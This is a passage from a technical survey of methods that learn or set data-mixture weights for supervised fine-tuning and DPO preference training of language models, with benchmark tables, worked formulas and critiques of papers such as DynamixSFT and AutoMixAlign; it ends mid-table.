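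MultiUAT instead rewards sources on which the model is uncertain. It runs the model 30 times on validation examples, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and averages a measure of uncertainty such as the entropy of the predicted words. On the four kinds of text, one version of MultiUAT scored 37.44 BLEU, compared with 36.42 for MultiDDS-S and 36.92 for the best fixed rule.

### Sampling within sources and by expert routing

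Source weights treat all examples in a dataset alike. *HBO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SFT method that also adjusts sampling within each source. The method divides every source into four groups by difficulty, judged by how little the instruction helps a small model predict the response. One scorer chooses among sources, and its reward is the source's gradient norm. Other scorers choose among the groups within each source, and their reward is relative perplexity.

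The researchers fine-tuned three models on a mixture of languages and on a mixture of general, math, finance and medical data. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model and data | Best fixed rule | MultiDDS | MultiUAT | Mixture-of-Skills | HBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B, languages | 48.50 | 47.34 | 47.35 | 47.79 | 49.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, languages | 46.25 | 46.86 | 46.80 | 46.44 | 48.07 |
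| Qwen2.5 7B, languages | 54.20 | 53.82 | 53.79 | 53.99 | 55.21 |
| EuroLLM 9B, tasks | 49.10 | 44.02 | 47.20 | 48.37 | 50.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tasks | 47.68 | 47.94 | 50.51 | 49.41 | 52.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tasks | 58.13 | 59.27 | 58.90 | 58.84 | 60.37 |

HBO performed best every time, but the three older methods did worse than proportional sampling on EuroLLM with both kinds of data. A learned schedule is therefore not a safe default, even when it has beaten fixed rules on other models.

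Much of HBO's advantage comes from sampling within sources. On the Llama model with multilingual data, adjusting only the source weights raised the average from 46.25 to 47.22, while adjusting only the difficulty groups within sources raised it to 47.46. Wang and colleagues also report that HBO depends less on its starting weights than Mixture-of-Skills does. However, two of the three Mixture-of-Skills rows in that comparison exactly match the MultiDDS and MultiUAT results on four of five benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

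*Dynamic Data Mixing Maximizes Instruction Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) bases the SFT reward on how the model routes tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The method counts how many of each dataset's tokens go to each expert in the last layer. A dataset's reward is the average distance between its pattern of counts and the patterns of all the datasets, so a dataset that differs from the others gains weight. This reverses the reasoning behind the similarity reward, because it treats similar datasets as redundant and assumes the model needs less of them.

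The researchers fine-tuned on equal amounts of chat, general task, math and code data. On LLaMA-MoE, which uses 3.5 billion parameters per token, the average over knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 28.59 with uniform sampling to 30.78. More than half of this gain came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 5.91 to 11.90. The GSM8K result depended on updating the weights every 100 steps. With three other intervals, the score was between 5.99 and 8.19. The average for a smaller model, MoLM, rose only from 21.53 to 22.00. For MoLM, the researchers mixed each new set of weights with 80% uniform weights, which kept every dataset's share between 20% and 40%.

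### DynamixSFT

DynamixSFT replaces the scorer network with a formula based on the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts, and has to balance trying all of them against playing the one that seems best. Each dataset is one arm. (EXP3, a different bandit rule, sets weights for preference data.)

Every 50 steps, the program computes a one-step look-ahead reward for each source:

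1. Take a batch and record the loss on each example, L_pre.
2. Make a temporary gradient step on the batch and record the new losses, L_post.
3. Average (L_pre − L_post)/(L_pre + ε) over the batch, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and undo the step.

The program then rescales the rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This exaggerates the differences when all the rewards are nearly equal, so the program also smooths them. Each source keeps a running score Q_i, which combines 95% of its old value with 5% of the new reward. If q_i is the source's share of the prior mixture and K is the number of sources, its new weight is

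p_i = (1 − γ) · q_i exp(βQ_i) / Σ_j q_j exp(βQ_j) + γ/K.

The sharpness β controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. The floor parameter γ keeps every source's probability at or above γ/K, so that no source drops out of training.

Suppose source A has 0.9 of the prior mixture and source B has 0.1. Their smoothed rewards are 0.2 and 1.0, β is 4 and γ is 0.2. The exponentials are e^0.8 ≈ 2.23 and e^4 ≈ 54.60, and multiplying them by the prior shares gives 2.00 and 5.46. Dividing by their sum gives 0.268 and 0.732. Multiplying by 0.8 and adding 0.1 gives final weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. The smoothed rewards start at zero, which gives weights of 0.82 and 0.18. A real run takes many updates to move from there to the final weights because each new reward counts for only 5%.

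Shin and colleagues tested the method on Llama models with Tülu 3 and the 16 datasets of Tülu 2. The table shows averages over ten benchmarks.

| Collection and model size | Proportional | MultiDDS | MultiUAT | HBO | DynamixSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 1 billion | 26.67 | 26.85 | 26.68 | 26.99 | 27.70 |
| Tülu 2, 8 billion | 50.00 | 50.99 | 50.87 | 50.98 | 52.57 |
| Tülu 3, 1 billion | 31.42 | 31.57 | 31.64 | 31.68 | 33.07 |
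| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 61.55 | 61.66 | 61.56 | 62.19 | 63.11 |

The results are averages of three runs, and the standard deviation for DynamixSFT was below 0.25, so the gains of 1.0 to 2.6 points over proportional sampling are unlikely to be noise. For the larger model on Tülu 3, the biggest improvements were in code and math, while the three knowledge benchmarks hardly changed.

#### How much the prior contributes

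The prior mixture matters more than the rewards. When Shin and colleagues removed the prior, q_i, from the formula, the smaller model's average on Tülu 2 fell from 27.7 to 25.9, below the 26.67 of proportional sampling. Starting from proportional weights but leaving the prior out of later updates gave an average of 26.3. In the first version of the paper, they reported smaller differences, with averages of 27.40 with the prior and 25.91 without it, and a gain of 0.59 points over proportional sampling.

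Without the prior, the weights stayed close to uniform throughout training, which suggests the rewards did little to separate the sources. The floor may therefore explain part of the method's success. At β = 0, the formula ignores the rewards and gives a fixed mixture of 70% proportional and 30% uniform sampling, because Shin and colleagues set γ to 0.3. Comparing DynamixSFT with this fixed mixture would show how much the rewards add, but the lowest β they tested was 2.

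The floor also causes heavy repetition of small sources. With 16 sources, it gives each at least 1.9% of the draws. One Tülu 2 source has only 140 examples, and a run makes about 640,000 draws, so each of those examples appears at least 86 times on average.

#### Long-term effects and computation

For a small gradient step, the drop in loss on the same batch is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. The look-ahead reward therefore measures how quickly the model can fit a source, but not whether this helps with any other source. Shin and colleagues argue that the rewards add up to the total fall in loss over the run, so a method that maximizes them does well in the long term. This would follow if every reward measured the same loss, but each one measures the loss on a different source, and a step that lowers one loss can raise another.

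DynamixSFT may also add more computation than the 12.7% that Shin and colleagues report. They compare this figure with 139% for HBO, 380% for MultiUAT and 760% for MultiDDS, all with 19 sources and updates every 50 steps. The figures match a count in which a forward run takes a third of the computation of a training step. For DynamixSFT, this count includes one forward run per source, but the reward also requires a gradient step and a second loss measurement, which bring the total to about 51%. HBO normally updates its weights every 200 steps, which would reduce its figure to about 35%.

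### What a high reward means

The rewards fall into three main groups, with expert routing as the reverse of the first.

| Method | Reward | A high reward means that the source is |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Skills | Cosine of hidden states | Similar to the other sources |
| MultiDDS | Cosine with validation gradients | Similar to the validation data |
| Mixture-of-Skills; HBO within sources | Relative perplexity | Still hard |
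| MultiUAT | Uncertainty on validation data | Still hard |
| HBO across sources | Gradient length | Currently learning fast |
| DynamixSFT | Relative drop in loss after one step | Currently learning fast |
| Dynamic mixing for mixture-of-experts | Distance between routing patterns | Different from the other sources |

"Learning fast" here refers to the model's progress on the source. Wang and colleagues describe gradient length as a sign that the model has more to learn from a source, while Shin and colleagues describe a drop in loss as progress. For small steps, the two signals are nearly the same, except that DynamixSFT divides by the current loss.

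A high reward in any of these senses does not guarantee that a source is useful. If a source contains wrong answers that follow no pattern, the model learns nothing general from them, so its relative perplexity stays high on new examples. The gradients also stay large, and one step on a batch can lower the loss on that batch. Rewards for difficulty and for fast learning could therefore both give this source more weight. Both would give a low reward to a good source that the model has already mastered, even if the model needs occasional practice to keep the skill.

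The experiments also provide little evidence that one meaning of the reward is correct. Wang and colleagues replaced HBO's source-level reward, gradient length, with similarity between hidden states, and tested each with three within-source rewards. The average score changed from 48.07 to 47.69, from 46.94 to 47.05 and from 47.22 to 47.15. All six combinations beat proportional sampling, which averaged about 46.25, but neither source-level reward was consistently better.

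Zhu and colleagues tested the reverse of their reward, which gave more weight to similar datasets. The model's GSM8K score fell from 11.90 to 5.84 and its MT-Bench score from 5.22 to 4.65, below the 5.07 from uniform sampling, although its code score rose slightly. The direction of the reward clearly mattered in this case, but Mixture-of-Skills also rewards similarity, measured differently, and improved MT-Bench scores. Random changes to the weights gave LLaMA-MoE an average of 28.50, about the same as uniform sampling, so they don't explain the original reward's gain either.

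### Why a schedule has no single weight

Unlike a fixed mixture, a schedule can change a source's weight during training. Suppose source A gets 80% of the draws in the first half of training and 20% in the second. Its average weight is 50% and its final weight is 20%. If the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, it is on average three times as high in the first half as in the second, and weighting each draw by the learning rate gives A a share of 65%. Reversing the schedule leaves the average at 50% but changes the final weight to 80% and the learning-rate-weighted share to 35%.

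The final weights are especially easy to misread. When Zhu and colleagues retrained LLaMA-MoE with the schedule's final weights held fixed, its average score was 29.68, better than with uniform sampling but about a point below the full schedule. Fixed weights based on distances between sentence embeddings, which involve no schedule, did slightly better, at 29.85. The final weights also differed between the two mixture-of-experts models, favoring chat data for MoLM and math for LLaMA-MoE.

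In HBO, the final sampling probabilities can depend on when training stops. For the English data, they alternated between favoring easier and harder examples in a cycle of about 800 steps, or four updates to the probabilities. Wang and colleagues see this as a useful curriculum. The cycle could also result from a delay, with the program continuing to draw hard examples until the next updates reflect the model's improvement on them.

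MultiUAT is the clearest example of two schedules with the same endpoint but different results. Its weights approached uniform whatever the starting mixture was. When Wu and colleagues started it from proportional weights on the four kinds of text, the model averaged 37.44 BLEU. Starting from uniform weights gave an average of 36.93, almost the same as the 36.85 from plain uniform sampling. Most of the benefit therefore came from the shift from proportional to uniform weights during training, and a simple preset schedule might have worked as well.

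Data order can matter even when the source weights do not change. Shin and colleagues split each Tülu 2 dataset into thirds by the loss that a larger model assigned to each example, combined the matching thirds into three groups, and trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the groups in sequence. Going from high-loss to low-loss examples gave an average score of 26.42 and a GSM8K score of 14.25, compared with 25.85 and 12.13 for the opposite order. Both runs used the same examples, and each source had the same share at every stage, so the source weights were identical throughout.

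## Learned weights for preference datasets

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete method for learning source weights during DPO. The method compares the model's loss on each source with the loss of a model trained on that source alone, because raw preference losses are a poor guide to which source needs more weight.

### The DPO loss

For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

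L = −log σ(β·m), where m = log[π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)].

Here π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under the frozen reference model, β is a positive constant, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The *AutoMixAlign* paper prints the ratios without the logarithms, apparently by mistake.

The margin m measures how much the log-probability of the preferred response has risen relative to that of the rejected one since training began. At the start, the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2 ≈ 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability rises by 5 for the preferred response and falls by 5 for the rejected one, the margin is 10 and the loss is 0.313.

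The loss is also 0.313 if the preferred response's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected response's falls by 20, although the preferred response becomes about 22,000 times less likely. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that DPO does not require the preferred response to become more likely.

### Why losses from different sources are hard to compare

Label noise limits how low the loss can go. Suppose annotators chose the worse response at random in a share ε of the pairs. A model that does not memorize individual pairs cannot get an average loss below

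−ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε),

which is 0.325 for 10% wrong labels and 0.611 for 30%. A high loss can therefore mean that the model has more to learn from a source or that the labels are unreliable.

Noise of this size may be common. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the responses in five open preference datasets with a separate reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the preferred response received the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so not every disagreement is a labeling error.

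The contrast between paired responses also varies by dataset. Most pairs in HelpSteer have similar scores, while the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, pairs working programs with versions that contain inserted bugs. A model can probably learn to tell the working and buggy programs apart more quickly than the responses in HelpSteer, but that doesn't make the dataset more useful.

Dataset size adds another distortion. Standard DPO sums the loss over all pairs, so a larger source has more influence on the total. Sampling equally from each source avoids this but repeats pairs from the small sources.

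Even a real fall in loss may not improve the model's answers. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the rejected responses and found that DPO's results changed little. Improving the preferred responses consistently improved the results, even when the quality gap within each pair stayed the same. They also prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the data never include it. In a real network, responses share parameters, so its probability can still change, but the loss does not specifically push it up.

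Giving more weight to difficult pairs can do harm. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that difficult pairs can destabilize preference training but were still useful for SFT on the preferred responses. These pairs may therefore need a different loss more than a larger weight.

### How AutoMixAlign works

The method has two phases. It first trains a specialist on each source with DPO and records the specialist's loss on every pair in that source. It then trains a general model on all the sources and computes a clipped excess loss for each pair z in source i:

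E_i(z) = max(L(θ, z) − L(θ_i, z), 0),

where θ are the parameters of the general model and θ_i those of the specialist. If Ē_i(θ) is the average of E_i(z) over source i, the goal is to

choose θ to minimize max_i Ē_i(θ).

Minimizing the largest excess loss, max_i Ē_i(θ), is a minimax problem. A weighted average is greatest when all the weight is on the largest value, so max_i Ē_i(θ) equals the maximum of Σ_i w_i Ē_i(θ) over weights w in the simplex. Training can therefore alternate between raising the weights of sources with large excess losses and updating the model to reduce the weighted loss.

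Subtracting the specialist's loss partly corrects for label noise. If two sources have 10% and 30% wrong labels, a minimax method based on raw losses could keep favoring the noisier source long after the model has learned all it can from that source. With subtraction, both excess losses can fall to zero if the specialists have also reached the lowest possible losses. But Corrado and colleagues measure each specialist's loss on its own training pairs, after three passes over the data. If the specialist has memorized some wrong labels, its loss on those pairs is low, and the general model's excess loss stays high.

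Clipping the excess loss at zero changes the gradient by removing pairs on which the general model already does at least as well as the specialist. Subtracting the specialist's loss does not change the gradient by itself, because that loss is a constant. Clipping each pair separately also sets a stricter goal than clipping the average for the whole source. Two pairs with excess losses of +0.3 and −0.3 average zero, but after each is clipped they average 0.15. Corrado and colleagues clip by pair because clipping the source average would bias gradients computed from small batches.

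#### Reweighting and resampling

The reweighting version draws equally from all K sources and multiplies their losses by the weights. It starts with equal internal weights q_i and updates them with

q_i ← q_i exp(Ē_i) / Σ_j q_j exp(Ē_j),

where Ē_i is now the average over the current batch. The weight it applies to source i is w_i = (1 − c)q_i + c/K. In the experiments c is 0.1, which prevents any weight from reaching zero.

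The resampling version draws from source i with probability w_i and trains the model on the unweighted average over the batch, which saves computation when some weights are small. In the update, this version replaces exp(Ē_i) with exp(Ē_i/q_i). This is a form of EXP3, a rule for bandit problems, the same family of problems behind the sampling in DynamixSFT. Standard EXP3 draws one option per round. Dividing by the draw probability q_i compensates for less frequent updates to rarely drawn sources.

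A batch of 256 pairs usually contains every source, so there is little to make up for, and the division has another effect. If the excess losses stay fixed and every batch contains every source, the internal weights settle at

q_i = Ē_i / Σ_j Ē_j.

For two sources with excess losses of 0.2 and 0.1, the weights settle at 0.67 and 0.33 under resampling. Under the reweighting rule, they would be 0.73 and 0.27 after ten updates and 0.99 and 0.01 after fifty. The published resampling curves fit this analysis. In the run with helpfulness and coding data, the helpfulness source still had a slightly higher excess loss at the end, and a slightly higher weight.

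#### What the convergence theorem assumes

Corrado and colleagues give a convergence theorem for resampling. After T steps, the largest source loss, averaged over the run, should be within an amount proportional to 1/√T of the best achievable value. The theorem assumes that all losses lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the rule for updating the model has low regret, meaning that for any sequence of sources, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed parameters by at most C√T for some constant C. They give gradient descent on a linear model with squared error as an example of such a rule. For reweighting, they rely on an earlier proof for convex losses. A language model's loss is not convex, so neither result covers the actual training runs.

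The theorem also uses plain losses instead of clipped excess losses. The proof sets c to 1/2 and multiplies each weight update by η = 1/(4K), while the experiments use c = 0.1 and η = 1. The proof also divides by the sampling probability w_i, while the published algorithm divides by q_i.

The last step of the printed proof appears to leave out a term. With the term restored, the proof shows only that the largest loss is at most about three times the best achievable value, plus a small error. Smaller values of c and η should repair the proof but would require more steps.

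### The three experiments

Corrado and colleagues ran all their experiments on Zephyr-7B, which had already gone through SFT. They used Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback for helpfulness, CodeUltraFeedback for coding and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. Standard DPO drew pairs in proportion to dataset size. The table shows average benchmark scores, which are comparable only within a column because each column covers different benchmarks.

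| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before DPO | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Standard DPO | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Equal merge of the specialists | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

AutoMixAlign had the best average in every column, but its advantage varied a lot. With helpfulness and coding data, standard DPO scored lower than the starting model and both specialists, and reweighting scored 6.6 points higher than standard DPO. With helpfulness and harmlessness data, equal sampling was almost as good as AutoMixAlign. When all three goals were combined, equal sampling scored lowest of the trained mixtures, mainly because its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, dropped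 to 27.70. The paper's largest reported gain, 9.42 points, is over this weak baseline.

The specialists' scores also show what each source does on its own. On ToxiGen, which measures the percentage of non-toxic responses, the starting model scored 51.60. The PKU-SafeRLHF specialist scored 100.00, but it did worse than the starting model on both helpfulness benchmarks. The UltraFeedback specialist fell to 36.10, while the Chatbot Arena and CodeUltraFeedback specialists rose to 69.77 and 76.31. That a coding dataset made the model much less toxic fits Ettinger and colleagues' observation that a preference dataset does not necessarily improve the skill its prompts suggest.

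#### Cost

Training the specialists takes as many updates as one standard DPO run on all the data. Training the general model takes another run, so the method takes about as much compute as two DPO runs, however many sources there are. Evaluating the specialists on their own data adds a little more.

With the same budget, a developer could try both standard DPO and equal sampling and keep the better model. Reweighting beat the better of the two by 6.3, 0.3 and 3.4 points. Merging takes less compute because it needs only the specialists. For helpfulness and coding, a merge with three quarters of the weight on the helpfulness specialist averaged 40.43, slightly better than resampling and 1.3 points below reweighting.

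#### Are the learned weights responsible?

Further tests with all three sources separate the learned weights from the clipping. Without clipping, the model trains on the ordinary DPO loss.

| Weights | Clipped loss | Resampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | 44.96 | not given |
| Equal | Yes | 52.05 | 52.61 |
| Learned during training | No | 51.42 | 52.61 |
| Learned during training | Yes | 53.18 | 54.38 |
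| Fixed at the learned average | Yes | 50.70 | 54.09 |

Clipping the loss or learning the weights was enough on its own to achieve most of the gain over equal sampling with the ordinary loss. When the loss was already clipped, learning the weights added only one or two points.

Corrado and colleagues evaluated one model for each setting, so some of these differences may be noise. With equal weights and clipping, reweighting and resampling are practically the same procedure, but their averages differ by 0.56 points, and their scores on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, are 9.69 and 13.90.

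The evidence from fixed weights is therefore mixed. For reweighting, using the average weights throughout training lowered performance by only 0.3 points, which suggests that the changes during training hardly mattered. For resampling, it lowered performance by 2.5 points, mostly because the MBPP score fell by ten. Corrado and colleagues conclude that adapting the weights is critical, but only the resampling result clearly supports this.

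#### The 11-task test

Another experiment tested when resampling is better than reweighting. Corrado and colleagues combined 10,000 harmlessness pairs with ten copies of the same 250 coding pairs and treated each copy as a separate task. Reweighting draws equally from the 11 tasks, so one pass of 12,500 draws includes only about 1,136 harmlessness pairs, and a large loss weight cannot make up for the pairs that are never drawn. Reweighting's ToxiGen score peaked at about 90%, while resampling quickly shifted its draws to the harmlessness data and reached almost 100%.

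They designed this mixture to be difficult for reweighting. In the ordinary experiments, reweighting had the higher average in two of three cases. Copying the coding data ten times also raised its share of draws under equal sampling from one half to ten elevenths.

### What a high weight means

The weights shift toward sources where the general model's loss is furthest above that of a specialist trained on that source alone. At the start, the general model's loss is 0.693 on every pair, so the excess loss depends only on the specialists. If one specialist has reduced the loss on every pair to 0.2 and another only to 0.5, the excess losses are 0.49 and 0.19. The first source then gains weight only because its specialist fits it better.

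Later in the run, a high weight means that the general model still fits a source worse than the specialist does. This may be because other sources conflict with it or because it needs more training steps. In the helpfulness and coding experiment, resampling first shifted weight to Chatbot Arena, then moved some back to CodeUltraFeedback as the gap between their excess losses narrowed.

A source can therefore be essential and still have a low weight. If the model quickly learns from the harmlessness pairs to avoid toxic responses, the excess loss on those pairs falls and the method shifts weight to other data. Leaving the pairs out from the start could still make the model far more toxic.

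There is much less evidence for learned source weights in DPO than in SFT. AutoMixAlign's results come from one model and three ordinary mixtures, each with two or three sources. The SFT studies cover models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and collections of up to 19 datasets, and some average results over several runs.

### Minimax weighting for groups of people

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies minimax weighting to groups of people who may prefer different responses. The method uses each group's raw loss, so it needs no specialists. It adds the group's identity to the prompt so the model can answer each group differently.

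At each step, the program draws a pair from group g with probability N_g/N, where N_g is the group's number of pairs and N is the total. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(η(N/N_g)ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the pair, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The factor N/N_g compensates for drawing less often from small groups. Ramesh and colleagues prove convergence for convex, bounded losses, which includes the case where only the last layer of a language model is fine-tuned.

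The experiments used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The most common answer in a country was the preferred response, and a random other answer was the rejected one. The model was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, fine-tuned with a squared-error variant of the DPO loss. Over five random seeds, minimax weighting improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and made the losses more equal across countries.

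The weights rose for the two groups on which the model had been least accurate before preference training, so they reflected the starting model's weaknesses as well as properties of the data. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when the groups are similar in size and difficulty, and warn that focusing on the worst group may lower average performance.

Raw losses also make the method vulnerable to bad data. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and describes an earlier remedy that discards some of the examples with the highest losses. Minimax weighting protects only against changes in group proportions. *TPO* (2026) adds further levels to the minimax problem, partly because the data within a group can also change.

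### Weighting individual preference pairs

Most other recent work weights individual pairs or trains reward models. *DreamPRM* (2025) learns one weight per dataset for a reward model that scores steps of reasoning about images and text. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) learns source weights for a reward model with several validation goals. The "mixture weights" in *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) combine several expert models instead of datasets.

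*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) estimated how each of about 8,500 summary comparisons affected a reward model's validation loss. It used the inverse-Hessian formula from bilevel optimization, restricted to about 1.2 million LoRA parameters. Removing the 10% of pairs estimated to be most harmful and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

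Plain gradient similarity was no better than random at finding harmful pairs but was better than the full formula at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, compared with about 56% when the full formula chose the pairs.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They compute how a small change in each pair's weight would affect a target objective after many training steps, adjust the weights and repeat. Looking only one step ahead gave much worse results, which supports the concern about one-step gradient scores in SFT.

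A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model was trained on 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a website where users compare chatbot answers. The target was science, math and coding preferences. The held-out loss was 0.578 with learned weights and 0.619 with the best method that only selects pairs. Weights learned on this small model also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters.

A single weight per source can miss differences in quality within that source. Without learned weights, adding 110,000 comparisons labeled by Gemini to 45,000 human ones gave worse results than the human data alone, because the reward model was trained on good and bad pairs alike. With a learned weight for each pair, the combined data gave better results than either source.

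Driss and colleagues also tried choosing weights so that the reward model would rank chatbots in the same order as human voters do. Over nine tests on chatbots held out from training, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without learned weights, 0.88 with weights chosen to lower the loss and 0.95 with weights chosen for the ranking. The reward model trained on the ordinary preference loss every time, so the gains came from the weights alone.

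*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that, for DPO, ideal weights for individual examples can recover the result of training on clean labels. Those weights depend on the true preference probabilities, which nobody knows in practice, so the method learns approximate weights.

### UltraMix, a mixture built by scoring examples

Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture without learning any weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled every prompt in the five preference datasets by task, difficulty and quality, and the reward model scored both responses. They kept pairs with good prompts in which the preferred response had the higher score, and removed duplicates. The preferred response also had to meet a minimum score, which was much stricter for Code-Preference-Pairs so that code would not dominate. Each source's share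 depends on how many of its pairs passed the filters.

The first version had 170,000 pairs and did only slightly better than TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. It was weaker on coding and instruction following, so Djuhera and colleagues added 17,000 math and coding pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks after DPO.

| Data for DPO | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
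|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models tested. This evidence is broader than AutoMixAlign's, but Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the recipe after seeing its benchmark results and then reported results on the same benchmarks. Adding the last 3,000 pairs also raised Llama's score by 0.68 points, a surprisingly large gain for such a small addition.

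A simpler test used only HelpSteer3, a newer preference dataset. Keeping just the pairs where the reward model agreed with the label raised the average from 51.53 to 52.25 for Llama and from 58.46 to 58.83 for Qwen. Keeping the pairs with the largest score gaps lowered both averages. Agreement with the label therefore seems to be a better filter than a large score gap, although these differences are small.

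UltraMix and AutoMixAlign used different models and data, so their results don't show which approach is better. The two could be combined, because UltraMix's filtering removes bad pairs and AutoMixAlign sets the balance between the remaining sources. Filtering first would also make AutoMixAlign's specialists less likely to memorize wrong labels.

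## What a mixture weight says about a dataset's effect

A mixture weight does not measure how important a dataset is. When Li and colleagues reweighted Tülu 3 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, math fell from 58% of the tokens to 13%, below the share of safety data. The GSM8K score fell only from 86.1 to 80.4, so much of the math data was probably adding little. But the model might have lost far more with no math data at all.

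### Four meanings of contribution

A dataset's contribution to a model can mean at least four things:

- Its weight is its share of the training data or loss.
- Its marginal value is how much the objective would improve with slightly more of it.
- Its removal effect is how much worse the objective would be without it.
- Its average effect is how much extra data from it helps on average, over many different mixtures.

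Marginal values, removal effects and average effects are attributions because they describe how a result would change if the data changed, while a mixture weight describes only how much of a dataset the model trains on.

An invented example shows how far apart these quantities can be. A developer splits a fixed budget between source A, with share a, and source B, with share b, so that a + b = 1. The trained model's score is

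V = 2(3√a + √b).

The square roots give both sources diminishing returns. Extra data from A raises the score at a rate of 3/√a, and extra data from B at a rate of 1/√b. These rates are equal at the best mixture, so a = 9b. The best weights are therefore a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which give a score of 6.32.

| Quantity | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the best mixture | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
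| Coefficient in the formula | 3 | 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Marginal value at the best mixture | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1 to 1 |
| Removal effect if the other source fills the budget | 4.32 | 0.32 | 13 to 1 |
| Removal effect if the run gets shorter | 5.69 | 0.63 | 9 to 1 |
| Average marginal value over all mixtures | 6 | 2 | 3 to 1 |

The effect of removing a dataset depends on what happens to its share of the training budget. If that share goes to the remaining dataset, removing A lowers the score by 4.32, to 2, while removing B lowers it by only 0.32, to 6. Both drops are larger if the developer shortens the run instead.

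A dataset's average effect depends on which mixtures the average covers. When every value of a from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average marginal value is 6 for A and 2 for B. For mixtures with at least 80% A, it is 3.17 for A and 4.47 for B, so B looks more valuable. Regression coefficients and Shapley values, two ways of estimating average effects, also depend on which mixtures or subsets are included.

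Removal experiments can also reveal effects that a mixture weight does not show. *Typhoon T1* (2025) reports SFT experiments on a Thai reasoning model that left out one kind of data at a time. Leaving out math lowered the GSM8K score, as one would expect, but leaving out code lowered the score on every benchmark.

### Why marginal values are equal at the optimum

The equal marginal values in the example do not depend on the square roots. Let V(w) be any objective for which higher is better, and let w be the mixture that maximizes it. Take two sources i and j whose weights can both still rise and fall. Moving a small share ε from j to i changes the objective by about

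ε(∂V/∂w_i − ∂V/∂w_j).

If the difference in parentheses were positive, moving data from j to i would improve the objective, and if it were negative, moving data from i to j would. Since w is assumed to be the best mixture, neither move can improve the objective, so the difference must be zero. This applies to every pair of sources that are not at a limit. Even if one such source has 60% of the data and another has 1%, adding a little more of either has the same effect on the objective.

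The proof requires a smooth objective but not diminishing returns or independent sources. It covers only sources whose weights are not at a limit such as zero or a cap. Li and colleagues derive the same condition for their SFT loss formula. The result does not cover weights set by another rule, such as AutoMixAlign's difficulty-driven weights, so sources weighted that way may have very different marginal values.

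The datasets are "worth the same" only for small changes to the mixture. In the example, moving 0.01 of the budget from A to B lowers the score by less than 0.001, and moving 0.05 lowers it by 0.018. The score stays within 1% of its maximum as long as A's weight is between 0.80 and 0.97, so the ratio of the two weights can be anywhere from 4:1 to 30:1. A search with noisy measurements could return any of these mixtures.

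### The shape of the returns

Even exact knowledge of the coefficients does not determine the weights. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, a pretraining method, estimate a source coefficient β_i for each source from many small runs. They then choose the weights that maximize

Σ_i β_i (w_i^(1 − r) − 1)/(1 − r),

where r, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. With r = 0.5 and coefficients of 3 and 1, this is the invented example apart from a constant. If no source has reached a cap and every coefficient is positive, each weight is proportional to β_i^(1/r). The same coefficients then give quite different mixtures:

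| r | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
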